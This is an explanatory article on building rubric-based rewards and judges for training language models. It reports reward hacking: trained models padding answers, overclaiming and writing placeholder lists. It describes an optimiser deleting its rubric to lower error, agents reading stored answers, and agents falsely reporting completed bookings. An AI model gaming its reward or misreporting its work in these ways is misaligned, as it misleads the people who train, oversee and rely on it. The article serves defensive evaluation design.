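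Before training a model, researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how each type of edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, less than the 1.1-point change from paraphrasing the answer. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward. An answer could therefore omit its main recommendation, mention one more relevant item and still score higher.

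### Criteria that count only as a group

The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer gets credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and let $G_k$ be the set of criteria in group $k$ and $W_k$ their total weight, ignoring minus signs. If $W$ is the total for the whole rubric, the score is

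$$R_{\text{grouped}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{k} \Big( W_k \prod_{i \in G_k} q_i \Big).$$

The product is 1 only when every $q_i$ in the group is 1, and otherwise the group earns nothing.

One question in the training data is from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria have a total weight of 233. ProRubric sorts them into four groups: recognising the emergency (59), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the likely examinations (36) and communicating clearly (20). Under a plain sum, an answer that misses a criterion worth 10 points loses 10/233 of the score, or about 4%. Under ProRubric, if that criterion is in the emergency group, the answer loses the whole group's weight, which is 59/233, or about 25%.

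In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short paragraph before training. The paragraph ends with a failure clause, a condition under which the answer gets no credit for the group, whatever else it contains. For the car accident, one failure clause applies if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge reads the paragraph and returns a single verdict, so no program has to multiply separate ones.

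The researchers also tried several other changes to the reward. All but the first row below show the same model after training, averaged over three runs:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
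| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 35.3 | 43.1 | 9,200 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum without losing coverage. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain was 16.3 points. Shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria barely helped. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so the way the points were combined was evidently part of the problem.

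The all-or-nothing rule may not be what helped, though. One overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit for each group (36.3). The researchers don't claim that the all-or-nothing rule is better. None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

The criteria themselves may also be at fault. Adding one criterion, which asked the model to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, raised the plain sum's result to 34.2, about as much as grouping did. That criterion carried a large weight and resembled the physicians' test, so the gain partly comes from training on what the test measures. But it also fits Mahmoud and colleagues' suspicion that rubrics leave out important faults. Grouping and the extra criterion together worked better than either alone.

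Compensation also did less damage in other subjects. Under the weighted sum, a model trained on science questions lost 11.2 points of appropriateness, as measured by four general criteria. Grouping the original criteria recovered little of that loss, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points. In creative and practical writing, training on the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

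Even in medicine, the model trained with ProRubric scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. Its answers were still three times as long, because the groups' scores are added together and extra material can still earn points in another group. Two judges compared the answers without a rubric and disagreed about whether ProRubric had improved the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained one in 80%.

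A model that imitated high-scoring answers, without reinforcement learning, reached 66.3 on appropriateness and about the same coverage as ProRubric. The larger version lost 12 points on GPQA Diamond, but the comparison still suggests that the medical data weren't harmful until the researchers turned them into a summed score for the model to maximise.

### Scoring each step on a random subset

Rubric Dropout, a method from Yang and colleagues, still adds up points but removes a random share of the criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. The subset is different the next time the question comes up.

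Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across thousands of questions, so a model can satisfy them everywhere by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. With a fixed rubric, this earns points at every step. If a random half of the criteria is left out at each step, it earns points only about half the time, so an answer has to do well on many criteria at once to score well reliably.

A short calculation makes this more precise. For answer $i$, let $\delta_{k,i}$ be its verdict on criterion $k$ minus the average verdict for the 16 answers. Its lead over the group is $u_i = \sum_k w_k \delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion is dropped independently with probability $f$, the lead has mean and variance

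$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(m)] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[u_i(m)] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_{k,i}^2,$$

where $m$ is the random choice of criteria. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. At 50% dropout, the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. The training signal for the first answer is much noisier, which should slow down learning from it.

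Yang and colleagues offer this calculation as motivation, not as proof of how the method works. It also suggests a problem for rubrics with one essential criterion. If the shop gave the decision a weight of 5 so that minor points couldn't outweigh it, a lead that came from the right decision would be the noisiest of all.

To measure reward hacking, the researchers needed a signal that the training couldn't influence. Every 20 steps, the training judge and the stronger judge both graded the model's answers to questions from benchmarks outside its training data. The researchers also tracked overclaiming, the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

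| | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: best score from the stronger judge | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| Medicine: average score, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine: overclaiming, steps 400–600 | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
| Science: best score from the stronger judge | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| Science: average score, steps 400–600 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science: overclaiming, steps 400–600 | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

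Dropout made little difference to the best score, but it slowed the decline that followed. Without dropout, the science score fell 21.5 points from its peak, compared with 16.4 when half the criteria were removed. By then, the model trained without dropout was writing mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all its science answers reached the length limit. In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what matters.

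The medical gains are small enough to be chance. The largest came from Qwen3-4B, which averaged 26.2 with 50% dropout and 23.2 without. This was one of the few settings the researchers ran twice, and the second dropout run averaged 23.1. The gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points in science are harder to attribute to chance, although each comes from a single run.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken random dropout, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after another is dropped. If a rubric states the same requirement three times, independent dropout at 50% removes all three copies only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group together. This improved the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six comparisons they report. However, the 2.8-point gain uses the weaker of the two Qwen3-4B dropout runs, and independent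 dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs.

Dropout doesn't stop points on some criteria from making up for failures on others within a given step. If the shop dropped two of its five criteria at each step, the decision wouldn't count toward the score in two fifths of the steps. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria from dropout, but they haven't tested it.

### Revising the rubric as the model learns

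Another approach is to change the rubric in response to the model's mistakes. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) starts from a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model responds only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it the point anyway. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit.

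To test how often judges give credit when the required content is missing, researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The required content therefore affected the verdicts much less than it should have. If some edits left traces of that content, these figures would overstate the problem.

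MetaRubric makes each criterion harder to satisfy with generic text. For each one, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1, for whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score is used. Another rule cuts the total by up to half if the answer is off-topic, incoherent or padded.

Training runs in stages, and the rubric changes between them in two ways. First, a separate grading pass finds the kinds of criteria that the model fails most often. Each criterion belongs to a group $g$ and has a weight

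$$w_k = \omega_h \exp(\tau_g), \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L}),$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for its level of importance, $L_g$ is the group's failure rate, $\bar{L}$ is the average failure rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. If the model fails a group 60% of the time against an average of 40%, and $\eta$ is 0.5, then $\tau_g$ rises by 0.1 and the weights in that group by about 10%. Limits on the changes stop an optional criterion from overtaking an essential one.

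Second, a language model proposes clearer wording for a criterion. For example, it might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon accept a revision only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. Between 30% and 61% of the criteria changed at least once, depending on the dataset.

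Compared with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with known answers, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models. On the hard part of HealthBench, it gained 2.5 to 3.2 points. But other versions of the training algorithm, which didn't revise the rubric, produced most of the same gains. MetaRubric beat the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points on PubMedQA, and with Qwen3-4B on HealthBench, one of them scored slightly higher than MetaRubric (13.28 against 13.02). Each result comes from a single run.

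The final revised rubric helped little by itself. Qwen3-4B scored 8.83 on HealthBench before training and 9.04 after Fan and Yoon trained a fresh copy on that rubric alone, compared with 10.56 after ordinary training on the original rubric. They suggest that a rubric adapted to mistakes made late in training misdirects training early on, so the sequence of revisions matters more than the final rubric.

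Changing weights has had mixed results. Tripling critical weights did not improve the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Yang and colleagues tested a method that favours the criteria on which a model's answers currently differ most, and it did worse than leaving the weights unchanged. MetaRubric's weight changes helped as part of a larger set of changes. Its reward is still built on a weighted sum, so new weights change how many points a serious failure loses but don't prevent other points from making up for it.

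### A gate on the shop's rubric

A gate removes that option. Suppose the shop keeps its original five criteria and adds one rule, that a reply without the right decision can score at most 1 out of 5:

| | Answer A (curt, right) | Answer B (courteous, wrong) | Answer C (courteous, undecided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the five criteria | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Gives the right decision | Yes | No | No |
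| **Score with the gate** | **2** | **1** | **1** |

Answer A now ranks first. The shop didn't have to rewrite any criterion or calculate a weight, and Answers B and C would stay excluded even if the shop added ten more criteria for tone and layout. Answer A's low score still shows that it could be more courteous and offer a next step.

A rubric needs an explicit rule for resolving conflicts between criteria. Pan and colleagues found that without one, judges tend to prefer whichever answer meets more criteria. Such a judge would let minor strengths make up for a serious failure even if nobody had asked it to add up points.

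Published gates differ in severity. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, has "blockers" that cap the score below full credit, for example at 0.60, and stricter gates that set it to zero. Fourteen of its 100 released tasks use the stricter gates. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* sets the score to zero if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. The traditional olympiad scale is similar in that it gives little credit for half a solution.

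### What a gate costs

A gate lets a single wrong verdict decide the score. If a reply deserves 5 points and the judge wrongly finds that the decision is missing, the score drops to 1. Without a gate, a wrong verdict on one of five equal criteria lowers the score by one point. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) points out that independent errors on separate criteria tend to average out in a sum, though systematic errors do not. A gate removes this protection for the criterion it depends on.

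Requiring an answer to meet several criteria at once raises the risk that a judge will wrongly fail it. If a judge checked eight criteria separately and had an independent 95% chance of recognising each one that was met, a perfect answer would pass all eight only about 66% of the time ($0.95^8$). ProRubric asks for one verdict on the whole group, so this calculation doesn't apply, but it risks the opposite error. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often credit a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it.

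If the judge is too lenient and accepts "you're still within our 60-day return window" as the right decision, Answer B passes the gate and is back at 5 points. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* is less exposed to this error, because most of its criteria are tests that a computer runs on the finished program. The shop's judge has only the returns policy and its own reading of the reply.

Partial progress can also go unrewarded. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four of the models completely solved between 1.0% and 3.8% of the tasks, so all-or-nothing scores would have made them look almost equal. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three. The benchmark therefore keeps partial credit and uses caps more widely than zeros.

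The loss matters more in training, where the model learns nothing from answers with identical scores. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) therefore recommends against reducing partial credit to a pass or a fail. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all of a question's criteria into a single group, all the answers had the same score in about two thirds of the sets of eight. Appropriateness held up at 36.9, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

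The shop would face the same problem with a model that rarely gets the decision right. If eight replies all lacked the right decision, most would score 1, whether they invented a policy or honestly referred the customer to the support team. Multiplying the score by a fifth instead of capping it would restore some differences, but Answer B would get 1 point and Answer C 0.6, so training would favor the false promise. The shop would still need a separate penalty for false statements to rank C above B.

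## How designers find and close loopholes

A gate protects a rubric against failures its designer has already thought of. To find other failures, designers draft criteria, try to exploit them, fix the ones that can be exploited, and test again. Language models can do much of this work, though they make mistakes at every stage.

### Drafting more criteria than the rubric needs

A designer reviewing a list of criteria can easily miss what isn't on it. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested whether a language model could write the criteria an expert would for due diligence, the checks a buyer's advisers make on a company or contract before a deal. They developed their system on 16 tasks and tested it on four others. Each test task had 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 criteria, which the system never saw.

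The system searches the same documents in several ways. One process proposes criteria freely, one goes through the contract clauses, one traces names and figures across documents, and one starts from stated facts and checks whether the finished analysis should mention them. A last process adds missing amounts, dates and clause numbers to the criteria already proposed. In the paper's example, a text mentions seven staff bonuses worth $1.85 million, but the attached schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. Comparing the two documents produces a criterion that requires the reviewer to point out the discrepancy.

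Together, the processes covered 87.6% of the experts' criteria on average. Adding a new way of searching raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates in the existing ways added at most 1.5. For the shop, this suggests checking the returns policy clause by clause and then reading old complaints, instead of asking a model five times for "criteria for a good reply".

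The resulting pool was too long to use, and choosing from it proved much harder than filling it. When Karkehabadi and colleagues kept only the 60 highest-ranked candidates, coverage fell to 34.9%. A ranking that was allowed to consult the expert rubric still covered 87.6% with 60 candidates from the same pool, so the right criteria were there but ranked too low. The system's ranking gave each candidate $c$ the score

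$$s(c) = \frac{1}{5} \sum_{c' \in \mathcal{N}_5(c)} \cos\big(\phi(c), \phi(c')\big),$$

where $\phi$ turns a criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $\mathcal{N}_5(c)$ is the set of the five most similar candidates, and the cosine measures how similar two criteria are. A candidate therefore ranks high when many others resemble it. If the shop's pool held ten versions of "is courteous" and one "agrees with the returns policy", courtesy would take the top places.

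A better ranking might close much of this gap, and the test covered only four tasks. The same model generated the criteria and judged whether they matched the experts', and no person checked its judgments.

Roy and colleagues met a similar problem in PReMISE, their system for drafting, testing and repairing rubrics that apply to many different questions. To draft criteria, a language model compares pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other, and lists 5 to 15 differences for each pair. The system then merges similar items, but only if no answer could do well on one and badly on the other. On UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, merging left 711 criteria. The system kept the 40 that each combined at least ten original items, then selected about 20 of these, favouring criteria that were common but different from one another.

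Roy and colleagues first chose criteria partly by how often each one distinguished the two answers in a pair. But a criterion can distinguish answers without showing which is better. Length, for example, separates many pairs, but the longer answer is preferred only about half the time. They therefore dropped criteria on which the preferred answer didn't usually score higher. Judges using the new selection picked the preferred answer in 68.6% of pairs, up from 65.0%. Most of the improvement came from UltraFeedback, whose preferences come from a language model rather than people.

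### Four tests of a rubric

PReMISE then tests the draft in four ways:

- **Structure.** Three judge models check five properties of each criterion. It should measure one thing, be free of contradictions, be possible to assess from the material provided, give concrete conditions for high and low scores, and have clear limits on when it applies.
- **Reliability.** Three judge models score the same 500 pairs of answers, and Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). One judge also repeats its scoring five times, and scores the pairs again with five rewordings of each criterion.
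- **Preference fit.** A judge with the rubric predicts which answer in each pair was preferred. Further measures show how many questions the criteria apply to and whether they measure different things.
- **Resistance to gaming.** An attacker model tries to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose.

The last test produces the *verified fool rate*. The attacker sees the text of a criterion and writes answers to exploit it. For a criterion that requires claims to rest on evidence, it might add citations and technical vocabulary to claims that nothing supports. A judge then scores each answer from 0 to 10, and a separate model, the verifier, decides whether the high-scoring ones are exploits or are in fact good answers. For criterion $r$, the rate is

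$$\mathrm{VFR}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[J(p_i, x_i; r) \ge \tau\big]\; V(p_i, x_i, r).$$

Here $N$ is the number of attacks, $x_i$ is the attacker's answer to prompt $p_i$, and $J$ is the judge's score. The bracketed term is 1 if that score reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. $V$ is 1 if the verifier finds an exploit. If the attacker writes ten answers, six reach the threshold, and the verifier finds an exploit in four of those six, the fool rate is 40%. Roy and colleagues used 500 attacks per criterion and a threshold of 7. The attacker was Kimi-K2-Thinking, the judge was DeepSeek-V3, and the verifier was Mistral-Large-3, each from a different company.

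The verifier matters because some of the attacker's answers score highly by being good, not by exploiting the rubric. Three people labelled 42 high-scoring answers, 25 of them from the attacker, and a majority judged six of those 25 to be good. The verifier caught 16 of the 19 exploits in the whole sample but also flagged six good answers. Roy and colleagues call the fool rate a lower bound, since a stronger attacker might find more exploits. But the rate could also be too high, because the verifier had twice as many false alarms as misses.

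### No rubric passed every test

Roy and colleagues compared their own rubrics with those from five earlier methods. One of these, AgentEval, derives criteria from a description of the task, and the other four use preference data. The figures below are averages over four datasets, before any repairs:

| Source of the rubric | Criteria | Structure (of 5) | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Preferred answer picked |
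|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 4.0 | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE | 20.0 | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |

No source of rubrics did best on every test, and agreement between judges did not reliably predict how well a rubric resisted gaming. Judges agreed fairly well when they used the Inverse CAI rubrics, yet more than half of the attacks on those rubrics succeeded. They agreed least when they used the Auto-Rubric rubrics, which had the lowest fool rate. AgentEval did well on both agreement and resistance to gaming.

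But a criterion can have a low fool rate without being good. Many of Auto-Rubric's criteria, such as a requirement to convert pounds to ounces correctly, fit only one question. On UltraFeedback, its criteria applied to an average of 3% of prompts, which gave the attacker few chances. AgentEval's four criteria are helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance, and "helpfulness" is the kind of undefined word that caused trouble in the shop's rubric. Roy and colleagues explain that the attacker struggles to find a clear violation of such a broad criterion because it accepts so many kinds of answer, while a specific criterion gives the attacker a precise target. So a vague criterion may have a low fool rate partly because it is hard to show that an answer violates it.

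The preference column is also less impressive when compared with the results for judges without a rubric. The researchers tested three judges with two prompt formats each, and in five of those six settings the judge also worked properly without a rubric. Across these five, judges without a rubric picked the preferred answer 68.7% of the time on average. No rubric did better, and the improved PReMISE selection reached 68.5%. In this experiment, a general rubric didn't help judges predict preferences, though it can still make scores easier to explain and repair.

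### Seven ways to repair a criterion

PReMISE repairs a criterion by collecting the cases that the judge got wrong, including successful attacks, and giving them to a language model with a fixed list of seven operations. The model may combine operations but may not invent new ones, a rule meant to stop it from quietly broadening the criterion. These are shortened versions of the paper's examples:

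| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Limit when the criterion applies | Provides complete code that runs | Score 0 if the prompt doesn't ask for code; otherwise as before |
| Name what earns no credit | Is well structured and organised | As before, but bullet points and headings that add no meaning earn nothing |
| Cap the score | Scored 1 to 5 for factual accuracy | As before, but at most 2 if any checkable claim is false |
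| Split the criterion | Is helpful, accurate and safe | Three separate criteria |
| Replace an abstract quality with visible evidence | Shows good reasoning | Identifies its assumptions, works through the steps and reaches conclusions that follow |
| Describe a known trick | Demonstrates expertise | As before, but listing technical terms without applying them doesn't count |
| Stop one part from offsetting another | The score is the average of several parts | If correctness scores below 3, the total is at most 2 |

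Splitting a criterion removes compound items, which judges often credit when only one part is met. Replacing an abstract quality with a concrete one gives the judge something to look for. The cap and the rule against offsetting are gates that apply to a single criterion instead of the whole rubric.

A repaired criterion can have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming, and it can't mention particular topics. These limits presumably stop the model from adding an exception for every attack in the sample. PReMISE accepts a repair only if, on separate data, it lowers the fool rate without reducing reliability by more than a set amount. If no repair qualifies, the criterion stays as it was.

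Roy and colleagues ran this search under two settings. One allowed no loss of agreement between judges on the development data, and the other accepted any loss in return for a lower fool rate:

| | Before repair | No loss of agreement allowed | Any loss of agreement allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fool rate | 46.4% | 36.0% | 29.9% |
| Agreement between judges | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.488 |
| Preferred answer picked | 65.0% | 64.9% | 64.8% |

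Under the stricter setting, the fool rate fell by 10.4 points, while agreement fell by only 0.012. At most part of the drop in the fool rate came from the repaired rubrics having 18 criteria instead of 20. Dropping two easily fooled criteria would lower the average by itself, but even if both had been fooled every time, the rate would still have been 40.4% without them.

After the repairs, 36% of the attacks still succeed. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, a writer who made five attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time, compared with 96% before the repairs. A model in training makes thousands of attempts and learns from the ones that score well. The fool rate is measured on single criteria. Fooling one of 18 may add little to the total score, but a trick that works on several criteria at once would add more. Roy and colleagues leave testing their rubrics as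 a training signal to future work.

### Rewriting the shop's criterion

If the shop replaces "states a return window" with "states the 30-day limit for electronics", Answer B's score falls only from 5 to 4, as it did with the similar rewording tried earlier, and is still higher than Answer A's score of 2.

Testing the new wording exposes another problem. An attacker who has read it could change one sentence of Answer B to "Our limit for electronics is 30 days, and your headphones still qualify." The reply now states the correct limit and still sends the customer on a wasted trip:

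| Rubric | Answer A | Answer B | Answer B with the new sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original criteria | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| "States the 30-day limit for electronics" | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| The same, plus a description of the trick | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, plus a gate on the right decision | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the shop adds that quoting the limit earns nothing if the reply applies it wrongly. That closes the new loophole, but no rewording can take away more than the one point the criterion is worth. In this rubric, Answer A wins only when the shop also changes how the points combine.

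### Evolving a rubric from known failures

When designers know which answers succeeded, they can use those outcomes to revise the rubric. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. Their method, RubricForge, is for judges that read a record of an AI agent's work and decide whether it completed the task. The serious mistake here is a false pass. For example, an agent may tell a customer it has booked a flight when the booking system returned an error, and a judge that relies only on the closing message will pass it.

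The method starts with a hand-written rubric, which the judge uses to score a few records. A language model receives the records the judge got wrong, along with their true outcomes, and rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence of success or failure. The method keeps the new version if it does at least as well as the best one so far on separate records. The judge never changes. On τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose outcomes a program can check, the rewritten rubric had five criteria, which required the agent to identify the customer, verify the order, complete the request with the customer's confirmation, use its tools without errors and communicate clearly.

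| 62 test records | Original rubric | Evolved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failures wrongly passed (of 52) | 9 | 6 |
| Successes wrongly failed (of 10) | 8 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 45 | 48 |

Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many false passes, but a drop from 9 to 6 is only one third. They acknowledge that the improvement in correct verdicts isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.248) and present the lower rate of false passes as the real benefit. But the same three records account for both differences, so the evidence for fewer false passes is no stronger. On a second benchmark, a simulated web shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures.

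The three records give an example of a useful revision. In one, the payment amount didn't add up and the booking failed, but the agent reported success. In another, the agent described the savings from downgrading a ticket but never made the change. Both passed under the original rubric, while the evolved one required the judge to check whether the agent had completed the request. Removing that criterion let one more failure pass.

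The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model that also acted as the agent. With each rubric, it missed eight of the ten successes. A judge that marked every record as a failure would have been right 52 times out of 62, more often than Qwen was with either rubric, and would never have made a false pass. A designer has to count missed successes as well as false passes, because a rubric that is impossible to satisfy produces no false passes.

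### When the search exploits the test

An automatic search for better rubrics can exploit flaws in the score it uses to compare them. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a system in which one language model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote another's instructions for rating code from 1 to 5, to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference scores. In an early version, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no rubric to apply, the judge returned prose without any ratings. The software then filled in a default rating of 3 for everything, which happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the empty rubric as the best one so far.

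RubricForge treats an unreadable verdict as a fail, which avoids false passes but leaves a similar loophole. Its search scores rubrics by how often their verdicts match the true outcomes. On τ-bench, 22 of the 26 records used for this comparison were failures, so a rubric that made every verdict unreadable would have got 22 right, while the rubric that won the search got 20. Quinn and colleagues make this less likely by keeping the instructions on output format outside the text that evolves. Giving equal weight to successes and failures would have removed the incentive to fail everything.

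Wahi reports other cases from months of running such systems on contracts, compliance rules and code. In one, some agents scored 100% by reading stored answers, though their true pass rate was 68%. In another, a wrong label in the test data led the optimiser to delete correct compliance rules so that its verdicts would match the label. Wahi's main remedy is to separate the roles. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes a change, and a third reviews it, but none of the three can apply it. Ordinary software runs fixed checks, which override the reviewing model's approval. The system also hides some test cases from the optimiser and plants a few that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

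Rewriting the rubric had limited success even when the search behaved as intended. Over six rounds on the code ratings, Wahi found that the gains levelled off and that the only reliable improvement came from constraining the order of the judge's output. The best-known such constraint makes the judge write its reasons before its score. A language model writes from left to right, so a score written first can't draw on the reasons that follow, and the judge may then write the reasons merely to justify that score.

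The finding rests on 54 code directories, and for 39 of them the reference scores came from a model that the researchers had tuned to match human ratings. Evidence from elsewhere is also mixed. When Mao and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to check the work before scoring, it made more large errors on mathematics answers. When a judge quotes its evidence, as in RULERS, a program can at least check the quotes.

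### Why rubrics go stale

A rubric can work well at the start of training and badly at the end without a word of it changing. If a share $p$ of a model's answers meets a criterion with weight $w$, the criterion contributes

$$w^2\, p\,(1-p)$$

to the variance of the scores, leaving aside its overlap with other criteria. This is largest when half the answers meet the criterion and zero when all of them do. At 95%, it is about a fifth of its maximum. Once every reply from the shop's model is courteous, the courtesy criterion has nothing left to teach it.

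The model's answers may develop faults that nobody had seen when the rubric was written. The untrained model that Mahmoud and colleagues started with did not tend to write very long replies, so a designer reading its answers would have had little reason to penalise length. Attacking the draft rubric can reveal some of these faults in advance, but only the ones the attacker tries.

Designers can draw new criteria from the model's current answers. One way is to compare its latest answer to a question with an earlier model's answer, and ask what has changed and whether the change is an improvement. The comparison might show that the shop's replies have begun to quote the 30-day limit and then ignore it. No reply did this before training, so a criterion against it would have made little sense then.

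It also helps to compare answers that both get full marks. Suppose a courteous reply with the right decision and the reworded Answer B each score 5 out of 5. A person who knows the policy will still prefer one of them, and the reason for that preference is the criterion missing from the rubric. PReMISE's drafting step extracts criteria from pairs of answers in this way, although Roy and colleagues apply it to existing datasets, not to a model in training. Comparisons between weak answers are less useful late in training, because they tend to produce criteria that the model already meets.

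New criteria can bring new loopholes, so each has to go through the same attack and checks as the original draft. A model that compares the answers may prefer the longer one and turn that preference into a criterion. Scores from before and after a revision aren't comparable, so a designer needs a fixed set of old answers to regrade and an outside measure that doesn't change with the rubric. Another reason for caution is that a rubric Fan and Yoon revised throughout one training run did little to help a fresh copy of the model.

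### A checklist for designers

- Search for criteria in several different ways, and don't choose among them by how often they recur. Karkehabadi and colleagues found most of the experts' criteria but lost more than half of them when they chose by similarity.
- Attack every criterion, even if judges agree on the scores. In the tests by Roy and colleagues, the rubrics with the second-highest agreement were the easiest to fool.
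- Attack it again after each repair. The fool rate was still 36.0% after PReMISE's repairs.
- Use a gate when a reply that fails at its main task could still win on minor points. Aich and colleagues found that such a failure can cost very few points, even in rubrics written by experts.
- Count false passes and false fails separately. In the test by Quinn and colleagues, a judge that failed everything would have had the highest accuracy.
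- Require evidence for each verdict. Wang, Shi and colleagues' judge gave far less credit to empty claims once its instructions ruled them out and required quotations.
- Keep some test cases hidden from any automatic search, and check that the judge is still returning real scores. Wahi's optimiser improved its result by deleting the rubric.
- Read the model's new answers during training. Liu and colleagues discovered that a model had misled both of their judges only when they read what it wrote.
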